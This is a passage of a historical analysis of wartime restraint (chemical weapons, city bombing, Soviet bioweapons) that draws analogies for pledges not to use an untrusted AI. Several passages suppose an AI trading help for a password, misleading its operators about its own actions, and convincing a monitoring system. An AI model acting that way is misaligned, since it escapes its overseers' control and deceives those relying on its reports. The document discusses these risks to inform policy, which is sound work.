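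On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. Because the gas came from cylinders and not shells, Germany could claim to have kept to the wording of its pledge. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and both sides later moved on to phosgene and mustard gas. A pledge against "hosting" an untrusted AI would leave a similar gap if a command could still use one running in somebody else's building.

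### A promise not to go first

After the First World War, chemical companies and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of new gases to win tariffs and funding. Price and Tannenwald think this backfired by frightening the public into supporting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised governments to forbid gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of civilians, as they might for high explosives. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban instead. The treaty containing the ban never came into force, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which also covers germ weapons.

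The Geneva Protocol forbids using gas in war but not making or storing it, and it provides for no inspections. Many governments attached reservations when they joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the protocol did not bind them toward states that had not joined it, and that they would be free to use gas once an enemy or an enemy's ally had done so. These reservations made the protocol what NTI's *Geneva Protocol* calls a no-first-use agreement. In the terms of the enlistment dilemma, it was a mutual pledge under which each side kept the means to retaliate if the other broke it.

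Germany joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so it did not bind them in their war against each other in the Pacific.

### Both sides prepare, and neither starts

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but neither relied on the promises. The British government had already issued tens of millions of gas masks, and both armies prepared for gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, quotes the head of German chemical warfare, General Ochsner, who thought the attacker had the advantage because it could choose the time, place and scale, the kind of advantage that makes each side fear the other's first move.

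The threat of retaliation can offset the gain from a surprise gas attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker would gain 3 from the surprise and lose 5 in a gas war afterwards. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation in kind is below 60 per cent. An enemy with full gas depots can raise that chance well above 60 per cent, but one with no gas cannot raise it at all.

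In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which kills in much smaller doses than mustard gas. By the end of the war Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of it. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany did, but Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, later testified that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. Ambros inferred this because the basic chemistry had appeared in publications and patents. If his account is accurate, a false belief helped to deter Germany from using a real advantage. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives other reasons why Germany held back: the newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, conventional attacks succeeded early on, and raw materials then ran short.

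Britain had promised not to use gas first, but when it expected a German invasion in the summer of 1940, it prepared to spray mustard gas on troops landing on its beaches. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He was willing to use it if Britain's survival depended on it, or if it would shorten the war by a year.

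The military planners replied later that month. They thought gas might help the Allies break through if their advance in France or Italy stalled. But gas would also slow a fast advance, and Germany could retaliate by gassing British cities. The chiefs, led by the air force, did not want bombers to carry gas in place of explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven. Churchill gave way, grumbling that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

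### The accidents that started nothing

On the night of 2 December 1943, German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari in southern Italy and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas spread across the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted over the town. According to Legro, the raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and many of the dead were victims of the contaminated water and air.

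Either side could have used Bari as a pretext for using gas. The Allies might have blamed Germany for the release, and Germany might have concluded that the Allies were about to use gas. The Allies censored the news and limited medical reports to general descriptions of the injuries. When they realised the secret would come out, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. Legro found several other incidents that also didn't lead to gas warfare.

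| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans | German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it and blocked plans for propaganda |
| Summer 1941 | German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns | The army decided that it lacked objective evidence |
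| 1944 | A German shell hit an Allied gas store at Anzio, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines | The Allied commander told his opponent it was an accident, and the German believed him |
| April 1945 | An accident at a German depot contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres | The Allies did not respond with gas |

The Anzio story rests on one British official's later recollection, but in the other cases too, officers chose the most harmless explanation available, sometimes on thin evidence. The two commands in the ceasefire case could not safely do so quite as readily. Mustard gas leaves burns that doctors can recognise, and one stray cloud would not have decided the war. But an officer who dismissed signs that the enemy had enlisted an AI might get no other warning.

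### Fear, taboo or dislike?

Churchill's complaint about parsons and warriors points to two explanations for this restraint, and the planners' worry about British cities points to a third.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest of the three explanations. Price and Tannenwald accept that it mattered but argue that it doesn't fully explain why gas was treated differently from other weapons. Britain and Germany also feared incendiary bombs and submarine attacks on merchant ships, yet they used both. In their view, decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart as a weapon that civilised states were not supposed to use. The taboo also contributed to the practical objections, in their account, because the ban discouraged armies from treating gas as a normal part of their equipment and so left them less ready to use it when war came.

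Legro gives more weight to each army's beliefs about war. British officers disliked gas because it was technical, involved civilian chemists in their work and complicated the battlefield. German doctrine depended on fast armoured columns, which gas would have slowed by jamming supply lines and filling field hospitals. Commanders who did not want to use gas had reason to overlook provocations. Legro tested this explanation on seven cases of submarine, air and gas warfare and found that it fitted all of them, while mutual fear fitted only two. The result is impressive, but he judged the military cultures and the outcomes himself, and the cases were few and came from one war.

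ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a post on a military historian's blog, argues that modern armies do without gas because it does not work well for them. But Price and Tannenwald argue that armies have never agreed on this, and that many have judged gas useful in some circumstances, as the planners of 1944 did.

Britain and Germany's restraint fits all of these explanations, because both countries had gas, both had signed the protocol and neither army liked the weapon. Cases in which one side was much less able to retaliate are more informative.

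| Case | Could the other side reply in kind? | Did the side named first use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Barely | Yes |
| United States against Japan, 1944–45 | Only near the battlefield | No |

Italy's aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, although Italy and Ethiopia both belonged to the protocol. Japan used gas against Chinese troops many times. Both cases fit the theory that countries withhold gas because they fear retaliation. Price and Tannenwald argue instead that the taboo protected only "civilised" states, and they cite Italy's claim that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as one. They are probably partly right. But the countries that Europeans called uncivilised were mostly countries without a chemical industry, so their explanation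 predicts nearly the same attacks as the retaliation theory.

The Pacific war is better evidence for the taboo. Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and tunnels where gas would have been very effective, and Japan could not reach American cities. Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying there was no threat of retaliation, because Japan had gas and could have used it against American troops and their Chinese allies. But the threat was much weaker than the one London faced. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports that in a 1944 US Army survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, 24 per cent favoured using gas on Japan first and another 67 per cent would have used it only in retaliation, so most accepted the rule in the protocol, which the United States had not ratified.

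The cases suggest that fear of retaliation in kind did the most to determine who was gassed. Legro's account better explains why the accidents did not lead to gas warfare, and the taboo best explains American restraint. None of these restraints did much to protect Ethiopia or China.

Outside powers did not retaliate for gas attacks either. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China, but reports of gas continued and the United States did not carry out the threat. When the British War Office heard in 1940 that Italy might be preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again, it decided not to threaten retaliation and ordered that any such attack not be publicised. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore strong evidence from China because India was vulnerable to a Japanese gas attack. The chiefs of staff still refused to accept such evidence in 1944,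 when India was no longer in danger. Neighbours who have promised to punish a faction for enlisting an AI could find similar reasons to ignore evidence that it has done so.

### How gas compares with other rules of war

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow tested the role of reciprocity on a much larger set of cases. He started with every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies and recorded how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including gas and germ weapons, prisoners, civilians and aerial bombing. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War, for example, is counted separately from Germany's treatment of French prisoners.

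Morrow and his assistants scored the seriousness and frequency of violations from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores and sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases that they could score from evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent none. Enemies usually complied to a similar degree, and in over 90 per cent of comparable cases they were no more than one level apart.

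Morrow then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, leaving out declarations of war because they happen only once. Of the eight remaining subjects, gas and germ weapons had the best compliance record and the treatment of civilians had the worst. He explains the order by who is able to break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether the soldier's government approved. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it, so a gas attack is much clearer evidence of a decision by senior leaders.

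Gas ranks high partly because of Morrow's method. He counted a side as complying if specialist histories did not mention it using gas or germs, and he assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons. A poor country that never owned a gas shell therefore counts as having kept the rule. He also counted the non-use of gas in the Second World War many times, once for each side of every pair of enemies.

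When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, by between 28 and 162 per cent depending on the comparison. Full compliance also became somewhat more common. The raw figures showed no clear effect of joint ratification, which appeared only after Morrow allowed for differences between subjects. According to the abstract of *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification did not change how other states behaved. Italy and Ethiopia show the limit of the finding on joint ratification, since both had joined the protocol but Ethiopia had nothing to reciprocate with.

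Morrow's theory also implies that a side is most tempted to break a rule when it is about to win, because a defeated enemy cannot retaliate. The Allies were in that position in early 1945 but did not use gas. They may have held back because they felt no need for it rather than because they felt bound by the rule.

Morrow's explanation suggests that it matters who in each faction can enlist an AI. If enlisting one takes a data centre and a general's approval, a breach will be like a gas attack in that the other side will know whom to hold responsible. But the AI might instead write to a captain and offer to plan his patrols in exchange for a password. The two governments could then end up arguing over violations that neither had ordered.

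### Destroying the stocks

The Geneva Protocol let every army keep gas for retaliation, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, does not. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep chemical weapons. The germ-weapons treaty of 1972 contains the same phrase, and most parties to the protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the two treaties, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025).

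Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then watch them being destroyed. They also visit ordinary chemical factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A separate procedure covers investigations of alleged attacks.

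The declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Few disarmament treaties have achieved as much, but the figure excludes any undeclared stocks.

Syria shows the difference most clearly. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and declared weapons at 26 locations. By the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stock. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons to stay in power. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 but could not make Assad open his remaining stores.

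Inspectors found more of the stock only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets at sites Syria had never declared, according to the Associated Press (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July, and in August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014.

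Members are also accusing one another of using gas in Ukraine. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 breaches since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The same statement cites three OPCW reports that confirmed violations at the front. The OPCW's samples contained CS, a tear gas that police forces may use but armies may not use as a weapon. The reports did not name the user, and Britain has urged the OPCW to do so.

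### What would retaliation in kind mean with an AI?

Retaliating with gas hurts the enemy, but a faction that answers a rival's enlisted AI by enlisting one may also hurt itself, which can make its threat to do so hard to believe. In the *q* model, if each AI is an independent danger, a side whose rival has enlisted does better to enlist too at *q* = 0.05, but to abstain at *q* = 0.2. At the higher value, the rival can work out that the threat to retaliate is a bluff. The side that fears the AI most therefore makes the least believable threat. If the second AI adds no danger, the threat is believable at both values, but carrying it out leaves both armies dependent on systems that may turn on them.

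Holding an AI in reserve could be riskier than stockpiling gas. Mustard gas in a locked depot does nothing until somebody fires it. To keep an AI in reserve, a command would have to keep its offer open or set aside machines for it to run on, and the AI might gain from either. The other command would also find it hard to tell whether the AI was in reserve or already at work.

Mistakes about the enemy would also have a different effect with AI than with gas. If Ambros's story is true, Hitler was less willing to use his nerve agents because he wrongly believed the Allies had them too. A government that wrongly believed the province had enlisted an AI might enlist one itself. It could not wait for the province to "use" the AI, because an enlisted AI would already be helping.

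The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have given up retaliating in kind, so they have to punish gas attacks by other means. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later Assad's air force dropped chlorine on Douma, and the United States, Britain and France responded with missile strikes. Neither response threatened Assad's hold on power, whereas losing the war would have ended it. If two factions pledge not to enlist an AI even when the other does, they would need another penalty that a desperate leader fears at least as much as defeat.

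## Why did restraint on bombing cities collapse in 1939–1940?

Britain and Germany never used gas on each other in the Second World War, but the promises they made about bombing at its start held for less than nine months. British bombers began attacking the industrial towns of the Ruhr in May 1940, and German bombers set London's docks on fire that September. Neither government had initially wanted to be the first to bomb cities, but by the time restraint collapsed, each could cite something the other had done as justification.

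### Roosevelt's appeal and the answers to it

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland each to declare that they would not bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" from the air, provided their opponents kept the same rule (Roosevelt 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). France replied the same evening, as Bullitt (1939) reported in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. Britain and France said they had already ordered their commanders to attack only strictly military objectives. Hitler told the Reichstag that he had given his air force a similar order, but that an enemy who took advantage of it would get an answer that would leave him deaf and blind, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939).

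These answers did not quite match Roosevelt's request. He had named places that bombers should leave alone, while the governments named targets that bombers could still attack. Their wording allowed an attack on a munitions factory in an undefended city, which his ruled out.

The meaning of "unfortified" was also open to dispute. By mid-September Hitler's headquarters had announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland. Roosevelt, in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, was asking the belligerents to renew their orders against bombing civilians. German aircraft and artillery bombarded Warsaw until it surrendered at the end of the month. Germany regarded the city as a defended stronghold, and Legro notes that historians still disagree over whether this made the bombing permissible.

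Many in the Royal Air Force (RAF) thought that Germany's conduct in Poland had already released Britain from its promise. According to *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for RAND, the air force planner John Slessor suggested striking power stations and oil plants in the Ruhr while the German army was busy in the east. The government refused because it had few bombers and needed them as the core of a larger force, the French feared raids on their own cities, and even accurate attacks on the Ruhr would kill civilians.

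In October the Cabinet decided that Britain should not be the first to "take the gloves off". It would consider attacking the Ruhr only if Germany killed large numbers of civilians from the air in an Allied country, or invaded Belgium. If Germany launched an attack that threatened to win it the war, Britain also meant to use its bombers in whatever way promised decisive results. When the German offensive came, Britain publicly reserved the right to respond to the bombing of civilians. Hitler could not have learned from that statement that Britain might also bomb Germany in response to an invasion of Belgium.

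### From Freiburg to the Ruhr

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain as prime minister the same day. That afternoon German bombers mistakenly hit Freiburg, in south-western Germany, and killed dozens of people. German officials blamed enemy aircraft and threatened to retaliate.

It took sixteen years to settle how Freiburg came to be bombed on 10 May 1940. For *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, Hoch (1956) questioned bomber crews, officials and air-raid observers on behalf of a historical institute in Munich. Bystanders remembered anything from one aircraft to eighteen, and many were sure they had seen the enemy. The trained observers agreed that no enemy aircraft had been over the city, and one thought he remembered a report of three German Heinkels. In 1947 the state government of Baden had announced, on the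 strength of a general's private opinion, that Hitler ordered the raid himself. Both official explanations before Hoch's assumed that the raid was deliberate.

British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, before the Cabinet had approved a campaign against German industry. The evidence doesn't establish why. Legro says the attack may have been an accident, and one historian has speculated that the RAF's Bomber Command acted on its own authority.

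Germany bombed Rotterdam on 14 May. German troops were besieging the city and had asked for dive bombers to support an assault. Their commander tried to stop the air attack because the Dutch were negotiating a surrender, but larger bombers arrived anyway. He fired red flares to turn them back, but at least half of the crews missed or ignored the signal. Sallagar puts the dead at 980, but London received reports of 30,000 casualties. The British Cabinet took the raid as proof that Hitler had abandoned all restraint and would soon bomb British cities in the same way. Sallagar thinks this was a reasonable mistake. Hitler had threatened to destroy Rotterdam if it held out, and Sallagar suspects that the German air commanders lied when they later denied knowing about the negotiations.

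On 15 May the Cabinet let Bomber Command attack targets in Germany east of the Rhine. Nearly a hundred aircraft set out for the Ruhr that night, but they did very little damage. Sallagar believes that Rotterdam triggered the decision, although he concedes that Britain would have started bombing sooner or later. According to Times Higher Education's *The Bombing War*, the historian Richard Overy instead attributes it to the desperate position of the Allied armies. A chapter on German doctrine in *Airpower in 20th Century* also rejects Rotterdam as the cause and cites the German occupation of the Channel coast, but German troops did not reach the coast until 20 May, five days after the Cabinet's decision.

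Overy's explanation fits the Cabinet's own conditions better. Germany invaded Belgium on 10 May and broke through the French line at Sedan on the 13th, so those conditions were met before Germany bombed Rotterdam. The exaggerated reports may have determined which day the British acted.

Germany did not retaliate. Hermann Göring, the commander of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, wanted revenge, but Hitler dismissed the idea. He supposed that somebody in Britain had panicked over the disaster in France, or that the RAF had acted without permission. He was wrong, because the Cabinet had by then approved the raids. Hitler still hoped that Britain would make peace and leave him free to attack the Soviet Union, so he had reason to prefer a harmless explanation.

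### The stray bombs on London

Britain did not make peace, and in August the Luftwaffe set out to destroy the RAF before a possible invasion. It bombed ports and arms factories, but Hitler had reserved the right to order terror raids on cities for himself. On the night of 24 August, about a dozen German aircraft missed their targets and bombed London instead. The targets included an aircraft factory and oil tanks some 20 miles east of the city.

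Sallagar thinks the British were bound to assume that the attack was deliberate, because they were expecting an invasion at any moment and other ports had already been attacked. Legro thinks the British had good reason to suspect a mistake, because so few aircraft had come and only four people had died. Churchill later wrote that the War Cabinet was in a mood to hit back and "raise the stakes". The night after the attack, Britain sent about 100 bombers towards Berlin. They did little damage, but three more raids followed within a week.

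Hitler called the all-out attack on London a reprisal, though he must have known that his own aircraft had bombed the city first, since the foreign press had reported it. He gave permission for the attack on 30 August, and on 4 September he told a crowd in Berlin that if the British attacked German cities, Germany would rub out theirs. On 7 September about 300 bombers attacked the docks in daylight, and 250 more came after dark, guided by the fires. They killed about a thousand Londoners, and the bombing continued almost every night for two months.

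Sallagar argues that Hitler bombed London mainly to divert attention from an invasion he did not want to attempt, rather than for revenge. The Luftwaffe had failed to win control of the air, his admirals and generals dreaded the invasion, and the world was beginning to mock him for not coming. Notes of a conference on 14 September support this argument. They record Hitler agreeing to cancel the invasion only at a moment of great success in the air. But the conference took place a week after the Blitz began, and nobody recorded the discussion that led to the decision to bomb London.

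### Bargaining, accident or plan?

In *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe*, first published in 1963, the political scientist George Quester treated the early restraint as a tacit bargain that then broke down. He began by observing that the limits on bombing lasted unexpectedly long, which is easy to forget after Hamburg and Dresden. In a later book, he suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin on purpose to draw the Luftwaffe away from British airfields and onto London. That would make the raid a shrewd move by a side that no longer gained from the bargain. Legro finds little direct evidence for this suggestion, and Sallagar objected that the RAF's fighters were not yet in serious trouble on 24 August, with their worst fortnight still to come.

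Overy puts more weight on British choices before the Blitz. Chamberlain had always opposed bombing cities, but The Spectator's *The Bombing War by Richard Overy* (2013) quotes Overy as saying that Churchill "had no conscientious or legal objections". A review in The National adds that the RAF had assumed before the war that Germany would bomb without scruple. If so, the British air staff already expected Germany not to keep its side of the promise when the British government made its own. Overy also suggests that British cities might have escaped the worst of the bombing the following winter if Bomber Command had not pressed its attacks that summer. He argues that even ineffective raids gave Germany a signal, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Bombers and the Bombed* explains.

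Plans on both sides help to test this argument.

| Date | Who | What they planned |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Hitler | Turn the Luftwaffe on Britain's will to resist when the moment came |
| April 1940 | British air staff | Attack oil plants and other targets visible at night if the government lifted its limits |
| 30 June 1940 | Alfred Jodl, a senior general on Hitler's staff | Periodic terror raids on British cities, which Germany would call reprisals |
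| 20 July 1940 | Churchill | Be able to bomb Berlin by 1 September if Germany attacked London |
| 13 August 1940 | German high command | Attack London just before an invasion to fill the roads with refugees |

Jodl's plan does not rule out Overy's suggestion that British raids provoked the Blitz. Jodl used the word "reprisals" almost two months before any British bomb fell on Berlin, but after six weeks of British attacks on the Ruhr. Hitler's memorandum of October 1939 is stronger evidence against the suggestion, because nobody had yet bombed a German city. However, he apparently meant to save attacks on cities for a final blow, and without the British raids he might have waited longer or found less support for them at home. Overy makes the better case about May, when the British already had a plan and only had to decide to use it. Hitler was mainly responsible for September, when he had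 an excuse ready to cover up a failed campaign.

Legro extends his argument about gas, which rested on what armies preferred to use, to air forces. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of the 1920s, had taught it that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. He promoted officers who agreed with him and founded colleges that trained others to think the same way. The Luftwaffe, by contrast, was organised mainly to support armies on the ground. Legro thinks this difference explains why Germany ignored the British raids of May while Britain responded to the stray German bombs of August.

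Legro also thinks that the RAF changed Churchill's mind. As late as 7 May 1940, Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany was stronger in the air. By 8 July he could see no way to win without a devastating bomber offensive. The RAF gave him most of his options, but France had also fallen between those dates. With no army on the Continent, Churchill might have turned to bombing whatever the RAF's commanders believed. Legro's theory has more difficulty explaining September, when the Luftwaffe began a kind of war that its traditions should have discouraged.

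### Where a conditional pledge gives way

A rule that allows attacks on military objectives inside cities protects civilians only if bombers can hit those objectives. In December 1939 German fighters shot down so many British bombers in daylight that the RAF turned to night attacks. By March, photographs of a raid on the island of Sylt showed that its crews could not hit much in the dark. British officers had concluded in August 1939 that it was "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target, according to Shepherd Express. Less than a year later, British night raids on industry came close to doing that. Hitler also told Göring at first to confine the attacks on London to docks and public utilities, but this did little to protect the people living around them.

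A pledge that let each command use an untrusted AI "for defence only" would have the same defect. If officers can't tell whether the AI is protecting their telephone network or using it to map the enemy's, they don't know whether they are keeping their promise.

The side that is hit cannot easily tell a mistake from a deliberate attack. Suppose that British ministers had thought a deliberate attack on London nine times as likely as a stray one, but that only one deliberate attack in ten would have been as small as the raid of 24 August. If stray raids are always that small, the raid's size should have reduced the chance that it was deliberate from 90 per cent to 47 per cent. An AI's intrusion into an enemy network might offer no such clue, because a deliberate intrusion can be as small as an accidental one. An enemy command that began 90 per cent sure that the intrusion was deliberate would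 then remain so.

The faction that hosted the AI might be no better informed than its rival. The Luftwaffe could ask its crews where they had been aiming, but the officers would have to rely on the AI's own account. That account might mislead them, since Anthropic found that the reasoning of one of its models had convinced the system monitoring it.

Britain could not have known that the bombs of 24 August were a mistake, and Germany did not explain. After Germany's false accusation over Freiburg, Britain would have had little reason to believe an explanation anyway. A direct line between the two commands would help with stray shells. It would help much less if the government could truthfully say only that its AI had done something and nobody knew why. The commands might do better to agree in advance that, after any such incident, the host would disconnect the AI and let the other side examine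 its records.

The size of the reply also matters. Sallagar thinks British leaders expected Germany to share their idea of tit for tat, but Hitler promised to repay them a hundredfold. A pledge should therefore state what each side may do after a breach. Otherwise, an AI asked to plan a "proportionate" response may apply a different standard of proportion from the officers who approve it, and they may not discover this until the AI has acted.

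Preparations also shape what leaders do after an incident. Bomber Command had crews, target lists and a theory of how it would win, so attacking Germany was the easiest order for Churchill to give in 1940, although he could have used the same aircraft more against invasion ports or in the war at sea. A command that already had the guarded building and a staff trained to work with the AI would find it easy to turn to the AI after an ambiguous incident, and would have experts on hand to recommend doing so. A pledge would therefore need to cover the building and the staff as well as switching the AI on.

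Britain lifted its limits as its ally was collapsing, and Hitler lifted his when he could not win the air battle he had planned. The British Cabinet had written down its exception seven months earlier, but only for its own use. If the province privately means to abstain "unless we are losing", the government needs to know that before it relies on the pledge. An AI that the province's officers already consult could lead them to invoke the exception sooner by giving them a gloomy forecast they cannot check.

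## How did the Soviet Union break the germ-weapons ban unseen?

In 1940 both governments could see where the bombs had fallen, even if they disagreed about why. The Soviet Union, by contrast, broke its promise on germ weapons inside laboratories and medicine factories, so for more than fourteen years after the promise took effect, other governments had little more than suspicion.

### A ban that depends on purpose

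In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its germ weapons, and by 1972 the country had destroyed them. Britain, which had already closed its programme, proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, without waiting for an agreement on chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then settled the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

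Members of the treaty promise not to develop, make, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The treaty has no list of banned germs, so nobody can get around it by inventing a new one. But much of the work of growing anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, which is allowed, looks the same as growing them to fill a bomb, which is banned.

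The British draft had banned research and provided for on-site checks. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. One of the programme's former scientists recalled that its results were so poor by the late 1960s that its commanders considered closing it. But at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion.

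The main part of the secret programme was Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The cover was convincing because the country had a large microbiological industry that did make such products. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Biopreparat reported to a directorate of the General Staff, the military high command. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technology, to make disease-causing bacteria and viruses hardier, more resistant to treatment and harder to diagnose.

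Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the standard history. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives their estimate of the programme's workforce as 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, run by Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Seven or eight were factories that could begin making germ weapons in a crisis and produce thousands of tonnes within a year. Inspectors looking only for bombs would have found little in these factories.

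The programme was less useful to the army than its size suggests. By 1990 the scientists had tested 13 agents, but the stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains. The bombers that would have carried them could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. He concludes that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

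### Sixty-six deaths downwind

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners, began to die of anthrax, which usually infects livestock. A military microbiology centre called Compound 19 lay just north of them. The first report abroad appeared that October, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that as more details emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, which the satellites had photographed at the time but nobody had known to look for.

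Soviet officials blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted that there had been a leak. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The deaths had also continued for about six weeks, although experts thought that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within days. Meanwhile, the American government was accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found no good evidence of this, which probably made him more sceptical that there had been a leak in Sverdlovsk.

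In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating infected meat. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their explanation.

He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could take a team to the city. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. But local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, and the new Russian government had a list of 68 dead, which it used to compensate their families. The team also interviewed relatives and read the gravestones. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. It leaves out three people on the government's list whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis, and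 adds one unidentified man.

They then worked out where the patients had been in the first week of April. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived, worked or trained in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five of the 60 came from other parts of the city and had been in the strip only for army reserve classes, which began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and hardly ever again that month. The first patients fell ill two days later. Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had shown that inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, which accounted for the late deaths.

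The study proved where the spores came from but not what they were for. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine, which the convention allows. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive research might have involved. American intelligence analysts thought that pounds of anthrax must have escaped. A former Biopreparat manager supported them, saying that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Other insiders said the leak happened because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent.

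### Two defectors and a president

Western intelligence on the Soviet program was poor until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the American intelligence from the 1970s meagre and often dubious, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

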